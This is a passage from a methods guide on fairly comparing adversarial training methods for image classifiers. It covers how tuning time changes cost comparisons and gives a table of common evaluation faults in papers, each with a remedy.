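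A second version of the plot can include tuning time. If a user will train $N$ networks, each point moves right by the search time divided by $N$. With the FGSM-RS search above and $N = 1$, a 1,902-second run moves to about 30,400 seconds, far longer than an untuned PGD-AT run. With $N = 100$, it moves by less than five minutes.

### Common faults

| Fault | How it appears in a paper | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
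| Equal epochs presented as equal cost | One epoch count for all methods, but training times that differ several-fold | Match GPU seconds or gradient passes and rescale each schedule |
| Speedup measured against an old recipe | The baseline's time comes from an earlier paper or a different GPU | Rerun the baseline in the new code on the same GPU |
| Attack steps counted instead of passes | PGD-10 listed as ten times as expensive as a single-step method | Count the weight update too, and check the ratio against the clock |
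| Weak baseline | A baseline several points below its score in other papers | Give it the same number of tuning trials and start from the best published setting |
| Settings or checkpoints chosen on test images | No mention of held-out images, or a final score equal to the best score in the search | Choose on held-out training images and retrain with new seeds |
| Extra techniques on one side only | Weight averaging or early stopping for the new method but not for PGD-AT | Apply them to every method, or show results with and without them |
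| Robust accuracy from PGD alone | No AutoAttack column | Run the full AutoAttack on every final network |
| Hidden collapses | A standard deviation of several points, or average robust accuracy above average clean accuracy | List every seed and state the number of collapses |
| Small gaps reported as wins | Bold type for a lead of 0.1 to 0.4 points over three seeds | Use a paired test and more seeds, or call it a tie |
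| Lower clean accuracy ignored | A ranking by robust accuracy only | Plot both accuracies at each budget |
| Tuning left out of the cost | The time of one successful run as the only cost | Report total GPU hours, including the search, validation and failed runs |
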